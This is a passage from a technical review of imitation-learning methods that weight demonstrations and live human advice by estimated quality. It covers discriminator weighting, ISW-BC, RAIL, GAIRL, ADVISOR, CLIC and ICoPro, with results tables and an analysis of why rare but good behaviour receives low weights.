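The second condition, which concerns the discriminator, is that its input features are fixed and would let a linear classifier separate good pairs from poor ones. Training doesn't directly optimize for that separation, because good supplementary pairs get the same label as poor ones, so Li and colleagues' proof also requires features for which the trained classifier ends up close enough to the ideal one. The proof doesn't show how to find such features, and it assumes a threshold δ that a developer wouldn't know in advance. In the experiments, δ = 0 worked well with neural networks that learned their own features.

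The theory also counts a pair as good only if the expert would visit that state and take that action, so a sensible recovery from a state the expert never reaches counts as poor. A later section discusses this problem.

Li and colleagues criticise DWBC for feeding log π into the discriminator, because the discriminator is then no longer guaranteed to estimate how often each state-action pair occurs. For a fixed policy, though, the state and action already determine log π, so an ideal discriminator would give the same output with or without it. But the policy changes during training, so a pair's score can shift even though the data haven't changed. The weights depart more clearly from the density ratio, since 1/(1 − d) is not a ratio of frequencies and the scores are clipped.

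Li and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated robots and five Atari games. One kind of supplementary data came from the training history of the agent that served as the expert. The other kind contained expert-like behaviour in which some of the actions had been replaced with noise. On the robots, this meant ten clean demonstrations and five with random actions, alongside a single trusted demonstration. The comparison also included DemoDICE, which *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026) describes in three stages: train a discriminator, use its output as a reward to fit a value function, and clone the data with the resulting weights. DemoDICE also penalises policies that move far from the combined data. The table gives average performance as a percentage of the expert's:

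| Tasks | Supplementary data | Trusted set only | Pooled, no weights | DemoDICE | DWBC | ISW-BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | Training history | 38 | 92 | 94 | 44 | 94 |
| Robots | Noisy actions | 38 | 35 | 49 | 62 | 69 |
| Atari | Training history | 32 | 50 | 48 | 7 | 50 |
| Atari | Noisy actions | 32 | 27 | 31 | 16 | 36 |

With the training history, most of the benefit came from having more data. The robot agents had learned quickly, so their histories were full of expert-level behaviour, and weighting beat plain pooling by only two percentage points. Noisy actions are a better test of a quality score. With noisy actions, pooling did worse than using the trusted set alone, and ISW-BC had the highest average on both groups of tasks.

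The averages combine results that varied by robot. With noisy actions, DWBC did better than ISW-BC on two of the four robots. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, DWBC's return was 3,317 and ISW-BC's was 2,624. Random actions are also easier to recognise than the consistent habits of human operators.

Li and colleagues also tried a task without a sequence of actions, classifying images in one style with the help of images in five others. ISW-BC raised average accuracy from 84.1% to 85.2%, while pooling lowered it to 83.6%. For one style, quick line drawings, the trusted images alone worked better than ISW-BC.

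### Filling gaps with a learned model

Reweighting can't help with states that neither dataset covers. Zhang and colleagues fill these gaps with data from the learned environment model mentioned earlier. These data can be wrong because the policy chose a bad action or because the model predicted an impossible next state, so the discriminator has to detect both kinds of error. It takes the log-probabilities from the policy and the model as inputs, and its scores weight the training losses of both, much as in DWBC.

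Zhang and colleagues' method, DMIL, scored 108.5 on Hopper with 2% of the usual expert data, compared with 53.5 for behaviour cloning. A version of DWBC that treated the generated data as its mixed set reached 81.7. They also trained a two-wheeled robot on about 50 seconds of human control. The robot balanced for more than 30 seconds with DMIL but soon fell with most of the other policies.

DMIL did much worse on recorded human demonstrations with a simulated robot hand. It scored 2.1 out of 100 for hammering and 6.1 for opening a door. It averaged 67.6 for turning a pen, but with a standard deviation of 57.9. Generated data apparently didn't make up for what was missing from the demonstrations in the two harder tasks.

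### When trusted data are scarce

A small trusted set causes two easily confused problems. The first is *class imbalance*. If training draws pairs in proportion to dataset size, with 10,000 trusted pairs and a million mixed ones, the ideal output for pair A falls from 0.80 to 0.04. The discriminator would then class pair A as mixed, although it is four times as common in expert behaviour as in the mixed data.

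The correction for dataset sizes described earlier undoes this shift. Alternatively, each training batch can contain equal numbers of trusted and mixed pairs, so that the correction factor cancels. *Learning Where to Simulate* (2026) takes this approach, using the same kind of classifier to choose training data for models of physical systems.

The other problem is that 10,000 trusted pairs provide little information about expert behaviour in states they don't cover, and balancing the batches adds none. Balancing can even encourage memorisation, because each trusted pair appears in training 100 times as often as each mixed one.

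Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, trained discriminators with trusted sets of various sizes beside a million mixed samples. When the trusted set was small, ordinary training was slow and unstable, especially at the beginning. Their method, RAIL (robust offline to adaptive online imitation learning), therefore gives the discriminator a rough target to aim for. It adds the following term to the loss:

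λ E[(d(s,a) − q(s,a))²], where q = p̂_E/(p̂_E + p̂_M).

RAIL computes the estimates p̂_E and p̂_M with simpler models. For each dataset, it clones a policy to estimate how likely an action is in a given state, and fits a *Gaussian mixture*, a sum of bell-shaped curves, to estimate how common the state is. Multiplying the two gives the estimated frequency of the state-action pair. Because these estimates are approximate, RAIL relies on them mainly early in training, keeping λ at 1 for the first 10,000 steps and then gradually shrinking it.

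Yoon and Seo argue theoretically that the extra term counteracts the shift that class imbalance causes in the discriminator. Balanced batches would do this more simply, so the term is more useful as a guide when trusted examples are few. The paper's main loss, as printed, also multiplies the mixed term by p_M/p_E. This would turn the odds into the square of the density ratio, giving pair A a weight of 16. The factor may be a misprint, because it conflicts with the output that the paper derives.

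The most direct test added the new term to ISW-BC and used 10,000 trusted pairs. Scores rose by 3.2 to 5.6 points across all four simulated robots. On Hopper, for example, the score rose from 82.5 to 88.0. Yoon and Seo did not compare RAIL with DWBC.

Other offline tests of RAIL measured robustness by adding random noise to the states the policy observed. Without noise, RAIL and three alternatives, including behaviour cloning, scored within about two points of each other. With the strongest noise, behaviour cloning scored between 1 and 10, the best alternative on each robot between 22 and 54, and RAIL between 39 and 62. But the alternatives were designed to learn from expert data alone, so the comparison doesn't show how much of RAIL's advantage came from the discriminator and how much from the supplementary data.

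RAIL's score depended on what the supplementary data contained. On Hopper with strong noise, it scored 12.6 when that data contained only recordings of fairly good behaviour. Adding mediocre recordings and part of an agent's training history raised the score to 55.5, and adding random behaviour raised it to 62.2. Yoon and Seo conclude that wide coverage of states can matter as much as quality.

### Updates after deployment

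RAIL can also keep learning once the robot is in use. It uses the Gaussian mixtures to estimate how familiar each new state is. If the states stay unfamiliar for more than 20 steps, RAIL treats the robot's recent state-action pairs as a new mixed set. It updates the discriminator, giving less weight to pairs from the least familiar states, and then updates the policy by weighted cloning. A single unfamiliar state doesn't trigger an update, because the policy may cope with it.

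No person supplies correct actions at this stage, so the robot can only repeat its own high-scoring actions more often. The discriminator must score those actions in states where it has had little training. In Yoon and Seo's tests, RAIL still improved more than GAIL, which started from the same policy and discriminator. RAIL's returns also fluctuated less on three of the four robots. A version that learned from all new experience performed worse, and updating only after a lasting shift cut training time by about 54%.

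The approach needs supplementary demonstrations that visit states missing from the trusted set, and visit them fairly evenly. Yoon and Seo acknowledge that it may not suit tasks in which every demonstration passes through the same few states.

### Approaching the ideal weights from rewards

Offline reinforcement learning uses logs that record a reward for every action, normally without a trusted set. In *An Optimal Discriminator Weighted Imitation Perspective for Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much a trusted set would help. They trained a discriminator to separate an added expert dataset from the original log, then cloned the log, weighting each pair by d/(1 − d) and leaving out those with low weights. On average, this beat two leading offline reinforcement learning methods on three groups of tasks. The comparison is unfair because the extra expert data are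 usually unavailable, but it shows that simple cloning can produce strong policies if the weights are good enough.

Their method, IDRL (iterative dual reinforcement learning), tries to approximate those weights using rewards alone. It builds on algorithms that estimate how much more often each pair would occur under a good policy than it does in the log. Xu, Li and colleagues found two faults in these algorithms. First, common versions estimate only the ratio of action probabilities within a state, so the best available action in a hopeless state can get a high weight even though a good policy would never reach that state. Second, the algorithms keep the target policy close to the logged behaviour, which limits how much the policy can improve when most of the log is poor.

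IDRL corrects the first fault by estimating a separate ratio for the states and multiplying it by the action ratio. As shown earlier, the state ratio can lower the weight of a correct action in a rarely visited state, but here it helps by keeping a network of limited size from learning about states that don't matter. To correct the second fault, IDRL deletes every pair with a weight of zero and repeats the procedure on the remaining data, so each round stays close to a better dataset than the one before.

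Both corrections improved the average scores:

| Version | Movement tasks | Maze navigation | Kitchen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.8 | 80.3 | 74.8 |
| One round only | 73.2 | 68.8 | 70.5 |
| Filtering by action ratios | 56.8 | 51.3 | 67.8 |

The last row partly reflects a problem specific to reinforcement learning. Filtering by action ratios breaks recordings into fragments, and the algorithm then overestimates the value of what would have followed the gaps. Plain weighted cloning doesn't estimate future value, so it would not have this problem. The repeated rounds also lengthen training, and Xu, Li and colleagues warn that the method may generalise poorly from small datasets.

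## Scoring advice that people give while the system learns

A person standing beside the cup-grasping robot during training can take over the controls, suggest a better action, or press a button marked "good" or "bad". Some of this advice will be wrong. Offline, the developer can train a discriminator on a complete log and check its scores before they affect the policy, but with live advice, the system has to weight each piece almost as soon as it arrives.

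### Why live advice is harder to score

People give live advice about states that the learner reached. DAgger and takeovers are designed to collect such advice, but it is harder to score. Suppose the robot knocks the cup onto its side and the person shows how to pick it up from there. Skilled demonstrators rarely knock cups over, so the trusted set has no similar pairs. The discriminator has to extrapolate and may well score a good recovery as poor.

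The meaning of advice also depends on the robot's policy when the advice is given. "Further left" is correct while the gripper stops 5 cm to the right of the handle, but wrong once the robot has learned to stop slightly to the left of it. An adviser may press "good" for a clumsy approach in the first hour, because it beat the previous attempt, and "bad" for the same approach in the third hour. A discriminator that trains on all the accumulated advice then receives conflicting labels for the same behavior, even though the adviser made no mistake.

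There is also very little data. If eight of an adviser's first ten corrections are right, a 95% confidence interval for the adviser's reliability runs from 44% to 97%, which is consistent with being right only half the time. Calculating this interval requires somebody to have checked all ten corrections. While the robot waits for more evidence, its early decisions to follow or ignore advice determine which states it visits next, and so what the adviser can comment on.

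Advisers are also silent much of the time. Lin, Harrison and colleagues (2017) point out in *Explore, Exploit or Listen* that recording silence as a rating of zero can cause problems if the task's own rewards can be negative.

### GAIRL: human ratings added to a discriminator's reward

Huang, Juan and colleagues (2021), in *GAN-Based Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration and Human Evaluative Feedback*, add human ratings to GAIL so that the agent can do better than its demonstrators. Their method, GAIRL, works as follows:

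1. The agent and a discriminator train as in GAIL.
2. A person watches and rates actions, with +1 for a good action and −1 for a bad one. Reaching the goal or failing earns a larger positive or negative rating, between 2 and 6 points depending on the task.
3. A second network, h(s,a), learns to predict these ratings.
4. When the discriminator correctly classifies 99% of the agent's pairs and 99% of the demonstrated ones, its training stops.
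5. The agent then trains by reinforcement learning on the reward −log(1 − d(s,a)) + b·h(s,a), and the person can continue to rate its actions.

The developer sets the number b, which is small at first and larger in step 5.

The discriminator scores only the agent's behaviour, by how closely it resembles the demonstrations. GAIRL doesn't score the ratings, so the same weight b applies to all of them. With b = 1, a pair with d = 0.7 gets a reward of 1.20 from the discriminator, and a predicted rating of −1 lowers this to 0.20, the same as a pair with d = 0.18 would get without any rating. Because h averages over similar pairs, it can correct for random errors in the ratings but not for a consistent bias. GAIRL also gives every demonstrated pair a rating of +1, to save the adviser work, so it would treat the two-second wait at the handle as an approved action.

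Huang and colleagues tested GAIRL on six simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a two-legged robot run. Trained programs supplied ten demonstrations per task, and the study's first authors gave the ratings. With suboptimal demonstrations, GAIL did about as well as the demonstrations or worse, while GAIRL reached or came close to optimal performance. Two other agents were tested, one that learned only from the discriminator and one that learned only from the ratings. Both fell well short of GAIRL in the harder tasks, so the two signals complemented each other.

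These advisers knew the tasks and the method well, and no experiment included careless or biased ratings. The results show that good advice can take an agent beyond its demonstrators, but they provide little evidence about bad advice apart from a hint in the best values of b. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, performance fell when b rose above 0.5, and the agent that learned from ratings alone did far worse than the demonstrations. The ratings were probably less informative on these tasks, so a lower b worked better. In this sense, b is a single weight for the adviser's quality. However, Huang and colleagues chose it by comparing final performance on the task's true reward, which a developer who needs human ratings usually doesn't have.

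### A discriminator that replaces the human judge

A robot that learns from a person's comparisons of its attempts may need hundreds or thousands of comparisons. Zhan, Tao and Cao (2020), in *Human-guided Robot Behavior Learning*, train a discriminator to make most of them instead. A person first watches pairs of five-second clips of the robot and chooses the better clip in each pair. The discriminator learns to give high scores to the chosen clips and low scores to the rejected ones. It then labels new pairs, using its score for each clip as the probability that the person would choose it. A separate network learns a reward from these labels, and the robot trains on that reward.

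The discriminator scores clips and treats every human answer as correct. A clip's score depends on what it was compared with. Early in training, a person may prefer a clip of a slow walk in every comparison because the other clips show the robot falling over. The same person would reject that clip beside the faster walks that come later, so the discriminator needs occasional new answers. In one experiment with a hopping robot, Zhan and colleagues updated the discriminator once or twice per training run.

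The table shows the final rewards on four simulated robots. The numbers in the first column refer to comparisons made at the start, and more followed during training:

| Source of the comparisons | Swimmer | Hopper | Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, 175 | 107 | 1,462 | 1,158 | −128 |
| Person, 345 | 140 | 2,758 | 2,712 | 292 |
| Discriminator, 50 | 167 | 3,961 | 3,485 | 808 |
| Discriminator, 175 | 131 | 4,124 | 8,238 | 878 |
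| Program that knew the true reward, 175 | 140 | 4,063 | 5,514 | 617 |

The discriminator's labels nearly always produced better robots than the person's. Zhan and colleagues suspect that human mistakes explain the poor results with 175 human comparisons. They also suggest, but did not test, that a trained discriminator could correct a tired annotator's answers. Mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because on Cheetah and Ant the discriminator also beat the program, which made no mistakes. Perhaps the discriminator's probabilities are easier to learn from than yes-or-no answers. The results may also vary a lot between runs, and the human results are averages of only three.

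A discriminator could check a person's answers against its own scores. If it scored two clips at 0.9 and 0.2 and the person chose the clip with the lower score, the answer would be suspect. But a discriminator that learned from the same person can only detect departures from that person's habits. If the person always prefers a fast but unstable walk, the discriminator will learn to prefer that walk too.

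So neither system weights a person's advice by quality. Both use a discriminator to supplement or replace the advice. RAIL's online phase computes quality weights, but for the robot's own actions.

### Estimating reliability from repeated feedback

Some methods without a discriminator do take the adviser's reliability into account. In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues treat feedback as evidence about which action is right, instead of adding it to the reward. Their method, Advise, describes the adviser by a consistency C, which is the probability that a single "good" or "bad" is correct. Let Δ be the number of times the adviser has approved an action in a given state, minus the number of disapprovals. If the action was as likely to be good as bad beforehand, and the adviser's errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives

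P(good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

With C = 0.8, three net approvals give the action a probability of 0.512/(0.512 + 0.008), or 0.985, of being good. With C = 0.55, the probability is 0.65. If C is 0.5, the probability stays at 0.5 however often the adviser approves, and if C is below 0.5, each approval lowers the probability.

The formula weights an adviser's feedback by its quality. Each net approval multiplies the odds that the action is good by C/(1 − C), which is 4 for C = 0.8 and about 1.2 for C = 0.55. Seven approvals from the less reliable adviser therefore provide about as much evidence as one from the more reliable adviser. Griffith and colleagues report that Advise is robust to infrequent and inconsistent feedback.

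The result is accurate only if the value of C is. If the developer assumes 0.8 and the true value is 0.55, three approvals appear to make an action 98.5% certain to be correct when the real figure is 65%. The adviser's errors also have to be independent, which they aren't if the adviser has misunderstood the task.

Counting approvals separately for each state also requires the agent to return to the same states, which a robot with a camera almost never does. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz therefore train a neural network to generalise from the feedback. They treat the true quality of an action as a hidden variable that the adviser's feedback reveals imperfectly. In simulations, the method matched or outperformed the alternatives on average.

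None of the systems in this section uses a discriminator to set the starting odds that an action is good, but doing so could improve on the assumption of even odds. If a well-calibrated discriminator gave an action a 20% chance of being good, one approval from an adviser with C = 0.8 would raise the odds from 1:4 to 1:1, and a second would raise them to 4:1. The discriminator's score would matter most for the first few pieces of advice, when there is little other evidence, and the adviser's answers would gradually outweigh it.

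### How reliable an adviser has to be

*Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (Cruz, Magg and colleagues, 2019) reports how bad advice affects a learner that can't tell it from good advice. A simulated robot had to wipe a table with a sponge and move a cup out of the way. Some wrong moves, such as reaching for the cup while holding the sponge, ended the attempt. A program that had already practised the task gave advice on a quarter of the steps. Cruz and colleagues varied the advice's consistency, meaning how often it was right, and the learner's obedience, meaning how often it followed the advice.

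Learners did about as well with advice at a consistency of 75% or 80% as without any advice, but at 95% they did about as well as with perfect advice. The chance of receiving only correct advice may explain why the difference is so large. The shorter of the two routes through the task has 23 states, so a learner receives about six pieces of advice along the way. The chance that all six are right is 18% at a consistency of 75%, 26% at 80% and 74% at 95%.

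More frequent advice made little difference, and at 75% consistency it slightly lowered the reward. A developer with a limited budget should therefore pay for better advice before more frequent advice, at least in tasks where one wrong move can ruin an attempt.

Obedience, the share of advice that a learner follows, acts as a single weight on all advice. When the advice was often wrong, learners that followed only a quarter of it did much better than those that followed all of it. When the advice was always right, full obedience worked well, and even 25% obedience clearly improved on learning without advice.

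These results seem to conflict with those for Advise, where an adviser with a consistency of 0.8 is very informative. They differ because the learners use advice differently. In the table-wiping task, the learner carries out each suggestion immediately, and a wrong one may end the attempt. Advise combines several answers about the same action, so later answers can correct a mistake.

Cruz and colleagues also found that the most successful program was not the best adviser. It had specialised in the shorter route and earned a total reward of 333 during its own training, while another program had practised both routes and earned −13. Learners did better with the second program's advice because the first had never visited some of the states they reached and could not give useful advice about them. People who give good demonstrations may likewise not give good advice. A single consistency value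 is also limited, since the same adviser can be reliable in one state and useless in another.

### Agreement with the learner

Lin and colleagues judge an adviser by how often its suggestions match the choices of the learning agent's neural network. The agent explores mazes in a copy of the video game Minecraft while a simulated adviser suggests actions. A trust value rises slightly when a suggestion matches the network's choice and falls slightly when it doesn't. The lower this value, the more often the agent follows the network instead of the adviser. A separate check reduces the agent's reliance on advice as the network's prediction error falls.

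The trust value changes slowly. With the constants that Lin and colleagues used, an adviser who starts with full trust has to disagree with the network roughly 230 times in a row to lose half of it. This protects a good adviser from the learner's early mistakes but also gives a bad adviser plenty of time to do damage.

Agreement with the learner is a poor measure of advice quality early in training, because the learner's choices differ from good advice as well as bad. Advice that always matches those choices also adds no new information. Lin and colleagues found that the check slightly slowed learning when the adviser was accurate, but the complete system was robust to highly inaccurate advice. A discriminator trained only on familiar behaviour has a similar weakness, because the corrections a learner needs most differ from what it already does.

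### ADVISOR: trusting what the learner can reproduce

In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020), Weihs, Jain and colleagues calculate a separate weight for each state. They designed their method, ADVISOR, for teachers who know things that the learner can't observe. In a four-door version of one task, the first door is worth 1 point but opens only with a code that the learner has to discover. One of the other three doors is worth 2 points, and the other two lose the learner 2 points each. The good door changes from one attempt to the next, but the teacher knows which it is and always opens it. A learner that imitates the teacher can only guess among the three, and loses two thirds of a point on average.

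ADVISOR trains an auxiliary policy that does nothing but imitate the teacher, using only what the learner can observe. The weight on the teacher's advice in a state is

w(s) = exp(−λD(s)),

where D(s) measures how far the auxiliary policy's action probabilities differ from the teacher's, and λ sets how quickly the weight falls. The main policy then minimises

w(s) · (imitation loss) + (1 − w(s)) · (reinforcement learning loss).

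If the teacher always chooses the same action in a given situation, the weight is p^λ, where p is the probability that the auxiliary policy gives that action. With λ = 4, the weight is 0.81 when p is 0.95, but 0.01 when p is one third, as it is for the three doors. The learner then ignores the teacher and looks for the code. In the experiment, ADVISOR earned the full point, while imitation alone earned −0.59 and reinforcement learning alone 0.

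Weihs and colleagues also tested teachers that gave random advice near the goal. In a maze with rivers of lava, ADVISOR earned 0.94 out of 1. Other combinations of imitation and reinforcement learning earned 0.74, and imitation alone earned 0.02. In a maze with walls instead of lava, the scores were 0.31, 0.18 and 0.05, in the same order, so bad advice still did considerable harm there.

ADVISOR reduced the weight of this advice because random actions are unpredictable. Like VILD, it would give high weight to a mistake that the teacher makes every time. It also needs a reward to learn from wherever it doesn't use the teacher's advice. The teachers in these experiments were programs, and their errors were either random or caused by hidden information.

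### Corrections as sets of acceptable actions

A quality weight changes how much a correction counts but leaves the corrected action unchanged. If an adviser's hand shakes, nearly every correction will be slightly off, so weighting helps little. A flexible policy may then fit each correction closely and reproduce the errors.

Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2026), in *From Action Labels to Sets*, instead interpret each correction more loosely. Their method, CLIC (contrastive policy learning from interactive corrections), takes a correction to mean that the robot's action was wrong and that some action in a certain set would be acceptable. Suppose the robot turns its wrist by 2° and the person corrects this to 10°. In one version of CLIC, the acceptable set is a ball around the corrected action, and its radius is a fixed fraction of the size of the correction. With a fraction of one half,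 any angle from 6° to 14° is acceptable. Training then raises the probability that the policy chooses an action in this set, by minimising

−log π(acceptable set | s).

If the robot later turns by 7° and the person corrects this to 9°, the new set runs from 8° to 10°. Together, the two corrections leave only that narrower range.

Another version of CLIC uses cones and can also learn from advice that gives only a direction, such as "turn further". Older methods convert such advice into an exact target a small step away, say 3° when the robot turned 2°. That target is an improvement at first but becomes wrong as the robot gets better. In CLIC, the acceptable set contains all sufficiently larger angles, including the right one, so the advice remains useful as the robot improves.

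Li and colleagues show that the sets eventually exclude all wrong actions for a state with a single connected range of right actions. This requires every set to contain at least one right action, the policy to keep trying actions that fit all the corrections so far, and the teacher to have some chance of correcting every poor action.

The experiments used a simulated teacher on four object-moving tasks. The main comparison was with Diffusion Policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random ones and treats each correction as an exact target. Ambient Diffusion Policy is a variant for corrupted data. The table shows average success rates, calculated from the published results for each task:

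| Type of correction | CLIC, balls | CLIC, cones | Diffusion Policy | Ambient Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 97% | 95% | 96% | not tested |
| Random noise added | 94% | 91% | 34% | 79% |
| Direction wrong by 45° | 96% | 88% | 30% | 71% |
| Direction only | 0% | 93% | 2% | 0% |

CLIC performs no worse when it interprets accurate corrections loosely, and it does far better than the alternatives when corrections are noisy. The last row shows that the set has to suit the type of advice. If a correction gives only a direction, the corrected action is a small step from the robot's own, and a ball around the corrected action usually leaves out the right one.

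CLIC with cones succeeded in 99% of attempts when the teacher corrected only one arm of a two-armed robot at a time. Diffusion Policy, which also copied whatever the uncorrected arm was doing, succeeded in 90%.

CLIC doesn't estimate how reliable an adviser is. The developer chooses the size of the sets in advance, and CLIC treats every adviser the same way. It assumes that every set contains a right action. If an adviser repeatedly points the robot in the wrong direction, that assumption fails, and the overlapping sets would settle on a wrong action. A quality weight could reduce such an adviser's influence, so it might work well in combination with CLIC.

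### Checking corrections against a rough reward

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, use a reward as a second source of information. A *proxy reward* is a numerical score that only roughly describes the task. For motorway driving, it might give points for speed and subtract points for a crash. Their method, ICoPro, repeats three phases:

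1. The agent acts, and a person watches short segments and corrects individual actions. The corrections cover at most 1% of the agent's steps.
2. The agent trains on all the corrections so far, until its preferred actions match a set proportion of them.
3. The agent trains on the proxy reward by reinforcement learning. Additional loss terms keep it close to the corrections and, in states without corrections, to its own recent choices.

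The agent learns the long-term value Q(s,a) of each action. For a correction that recommends action a* in state s, the loss is

max_a [Q(s,a) + m(a)] − Q(s,a*),

where m(a) is 0 for the recommended action and a fixed positive margin for all others. The loss is zero only if the recommended action's value exceeds all the others by at least this margin. If the action has a value of 5, the next best has 4.8 and the margin is 0.5, for example, the loss is 0.3.

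ICoPro doesn't weight individual corrections. If a correction is bad, the proxy reward can lower the estimated value of the recommended action, while the correction keeps raising it. The outcome depends on how strong the two signals are.

In experiments on Atari games, the labellers were programs of limited skill. In Boxing, ICoPro scored 61.5, compared with 66.1 for its labeller, 25.0 for an agent that learned from corrections alone and 2.0 for one that learned from the proxy reward alone. ICoPro scored higher than its labeller in Seaquest (1,275 to 1,072) but lower in Hero (23,344 to 26,866).

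Jiang and colleagues then replaced some of the corrections with random actions. ICoPro remained robust as long as fewer than 25% were random, and with 50% it could still do significantly better than the labellers. In the table-wiping experiment, by contrast, advice that was wrong a quarter of the time didn't help at all. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but one likely reason for the difference is that ICoPro's corrections arrive after the agent has acted, so a bad one affects what the agent learns but can't immediately end an attempt.

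A small study with real people used 500 corrections. In the video game Pong, ICoPro scored 7.8, while a policy cloned from the same corrections scored −11.3. In simulated motorway driving, ICoPro drove slightly faster than the cloned policy and crashed in 22% of attempts, compared with 41% for the cloned policy.

Jiang and colleagues expect corrections and proxy rewards to go wrong in different situations, so that each can compensate for the other's faults. But sometimes both will go wrong in the same situation. If the proxy reward favours speed and the adviser likes to drive close behind other cars, both will encourage tailgating, and the reward will seem to confirm the bad advice.

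## Why unusual but good behaviour gets a low score

A person's correction can be right and still get a low score, because the discriminator measures how typical a state-action pair is of the trusted data, and good behaviour can be rare. Pairs A and B had weights of 4 and 0.1. Suppose a third pair, C, is the first step of a good alternative route to the cup, and makes up 0.1% of the trusted set and 2% of the mixed set. The best possible discriminator outputs 0.1/(0.1 + 2), or about 0.05, and the quality weight is 0.1/2 = 0.05. C gets one eightieth of A's weight and half of B's, even if B is a clumsy grasp, because the calculation doesn't take into account whether the route works.

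Pair C may be rare in the trusted set because experts seldom take that route, or because the set is too small. Suppose experts take it in one demonstration out of 20. A trusted set of three demonstrations then has an 86% chance of not including the route, and a set of ten has a 60% chance. The developer would need 59 demonstrations for a 95% chance of including it. Positive-unlabelled learning doesn't solve this, because its ideal score, α p_E/p_M, contains the same ratio. With α = 0.25, pair C scores 0.0125.

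How much harm a low score does depends on the other data for the same state. If A and C are the two actions at a fork, a policy trained on unweighted data chooses each half the time, and one trained on weighted data chooses C about 1% of the time. The robot still reaches the cup by A's route, so the loss matters only when something blocks that route. In states that occur only on C's route, a network of limited size will fit the low-weight state-action pairs poorly, and a method that ignores pairs below a threshold may discard them.

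*Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case. If the whole mixed set is good but unlike the expert's behaviour, a well-trained discriminator gives every state-action pair in it a small weight, and the policy learns mainly from the few expert demonstrations. The paper proposes comparing each action with what the policy would do instead.

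### How rare actions become rarer

In WGAIL, an action's weight also depends on π(a|s), the agent's current probability of taking it, so an action that the agent rarely takes can get a low weight. With β = 1 and d = 0.8, an action that the agent takes half the time gets a weight of √(4 × 0.5) = 1.41, while one that it takes 2% of the time gets √(4 × 0.02) = 0.28.

Wang and colleagues consider the policy term beneficial because the agent learns more from what has already worked for it. But they acknowledge that using action frequency instead of advantage makes improbable pairs even less probable.

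A low weight can create a feedback loop. It gives the agent less reason to reproduce an action, so π(a|s) falls, which lowers the next weight further. For example, if the agent's probability for an action falls from 10% to 2% while d stays at 0.8, the weight falls from 0.63 to 0.28. An ideal discriminator would prevent this. As the agent takes the action less often, the action is more likely to have come from a demonstrator, so d should rise to 0.95, which keeps the weight at 0.63.

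Even with an ideal discriminator, rare actions get low weights. Under WGAIL's assumptions, each update replaces an action's weight w with (w·π_D)^(1/(β+1)), where π_D is how often the demonstrators choose that action in that state. With β = 1 and a starting weight of 1, the weight of an action they choose 2% of the time falls to 0.14, 0.05 and 0.03 in the first three updates and settles at 0.02. The weight of an action they choose half the time settles at 0.5. The second action is 25 times as frequent and has 25 times the weight, so it counts 625 times as much after weighting.

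In theory, the loop therefore has a floor. But a real discriminator trains on few examples of a rare pair and may not respond in time, in which case the floor is not guaranteed. WGAIL limits the damage by stopping weight estimation early, which reduces the number of updates.

BCND, the cloning method mentioned earlier (Sasaki and Yamashina, 2021, *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*), has a similar loop without a floor. It weights the data by the policies learned in the previous round, which favours the majority's behaviour, as *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) points out. Suppose demonstrators choose between two equally good actions 60% and 40% of the time, and each new policy fits its weighted data exactly. The more common action's share rises to 69% after one round of weighting and 92% after five, and approaches 100% with further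 rounds.

### Does good behaviour cluster?

These losses would matter little if rare actions were nearly always mistakes. Wang and colleagues rely on the informal argument that good demonstrations cluster while mistakes scatter.

The premise fails when people make the same mistake but succeed in different ways. Suppose ten operators reach for a cup. Six do it well, two from each of three directions, and the other four bump the cup before grasping it. Bumping is the most common single action, at 40%, compared with 20% for each good approach. WGAIL's ideal weights with β = 1 square these frequencies, which raises the share of bumping to 57%, a majority of the weighted data.

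Good behaviour does vary in this way. In *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors*, Wang, Merel and colleagues (2017) trained 60 policies to make a simulated two-legged robot move at chosen speeds. The reward had few other requirements, and the policies developed several idiosyncratic styles of movement. Li, Song and Ermon (2017) point out in *InfoGAIL* that even one person may respond differently to the same situation, with near-optimal results each time.

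WGAIL's experiments are a weak test of the premise. The optimal demonstrations for each task came from a single trained policy, so the good behaviour was bound to be fairly uniform. A stronger test would combine several different good policies with a mistake that many demonstrators share.

### Recoveries and corrections

Recoveries are rare in expert data because they begin in states that experts avoid. Selecting the trusted set more carefully may make the problem worse, since flawless demonstrations contain no mistakes to recover from.

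Wang, Merel and colleagues note that a cloned policy learns to correct its mistakes only if corrections appear often in the training data. Giving corrections low weights has much the same effect as removing them. If 50 of 1,000 pairs are corrections, each with a weight of 0.05, together they count as 2.5 pairs.

Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning*, studied this problem in recorded data. In one example, an agent must cross a grid of four connected rooms. The single expert demonstration covers one starting square, while a larger dataset of uneven quality covers many others. Two methods, DWBC and ISW-BC, give more weight to state-action pairs that resemble the expert's. When the agent started elsewhere, their policies couldn't get back to the expert's route, although the larger dataset contained useful moves.

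Yue and colleagues' method, ILID, adds to ISW-BC a second set of training pairs: actions that led towards states the expert had visited, whether or not the actions themselves looked expert-like. In the main comparison, each task had between one and 25 expert demonstrations and 1,000 of low quality. The table shows average scores for four groups of tasks, calculated from the published results, where 0 is a random policy and 100 the expert:

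| Tasks | Expert data only | DWBC | ISW-BC | ILID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running | 2 | 37 | 38 | 56 |
| Mazes | 1 | 7 | 7 | 59 |
| Robot hand | 12 | 13 | 9 | 45 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 38 |

Resemblance-based weights helped with walking and running but hardly at all elsewhere. Yue and colleagues explain that these weights limit training to the few states in the expert data, and mazes and manipulation require long sequences of precise actions. DWBC and ISW-BC did better than ILID on Hopper, so the extra pairs don't always help. Those pairs include many ordinary steps towards the goal as well as recoveries from mistakes, so the table measures their combined value.

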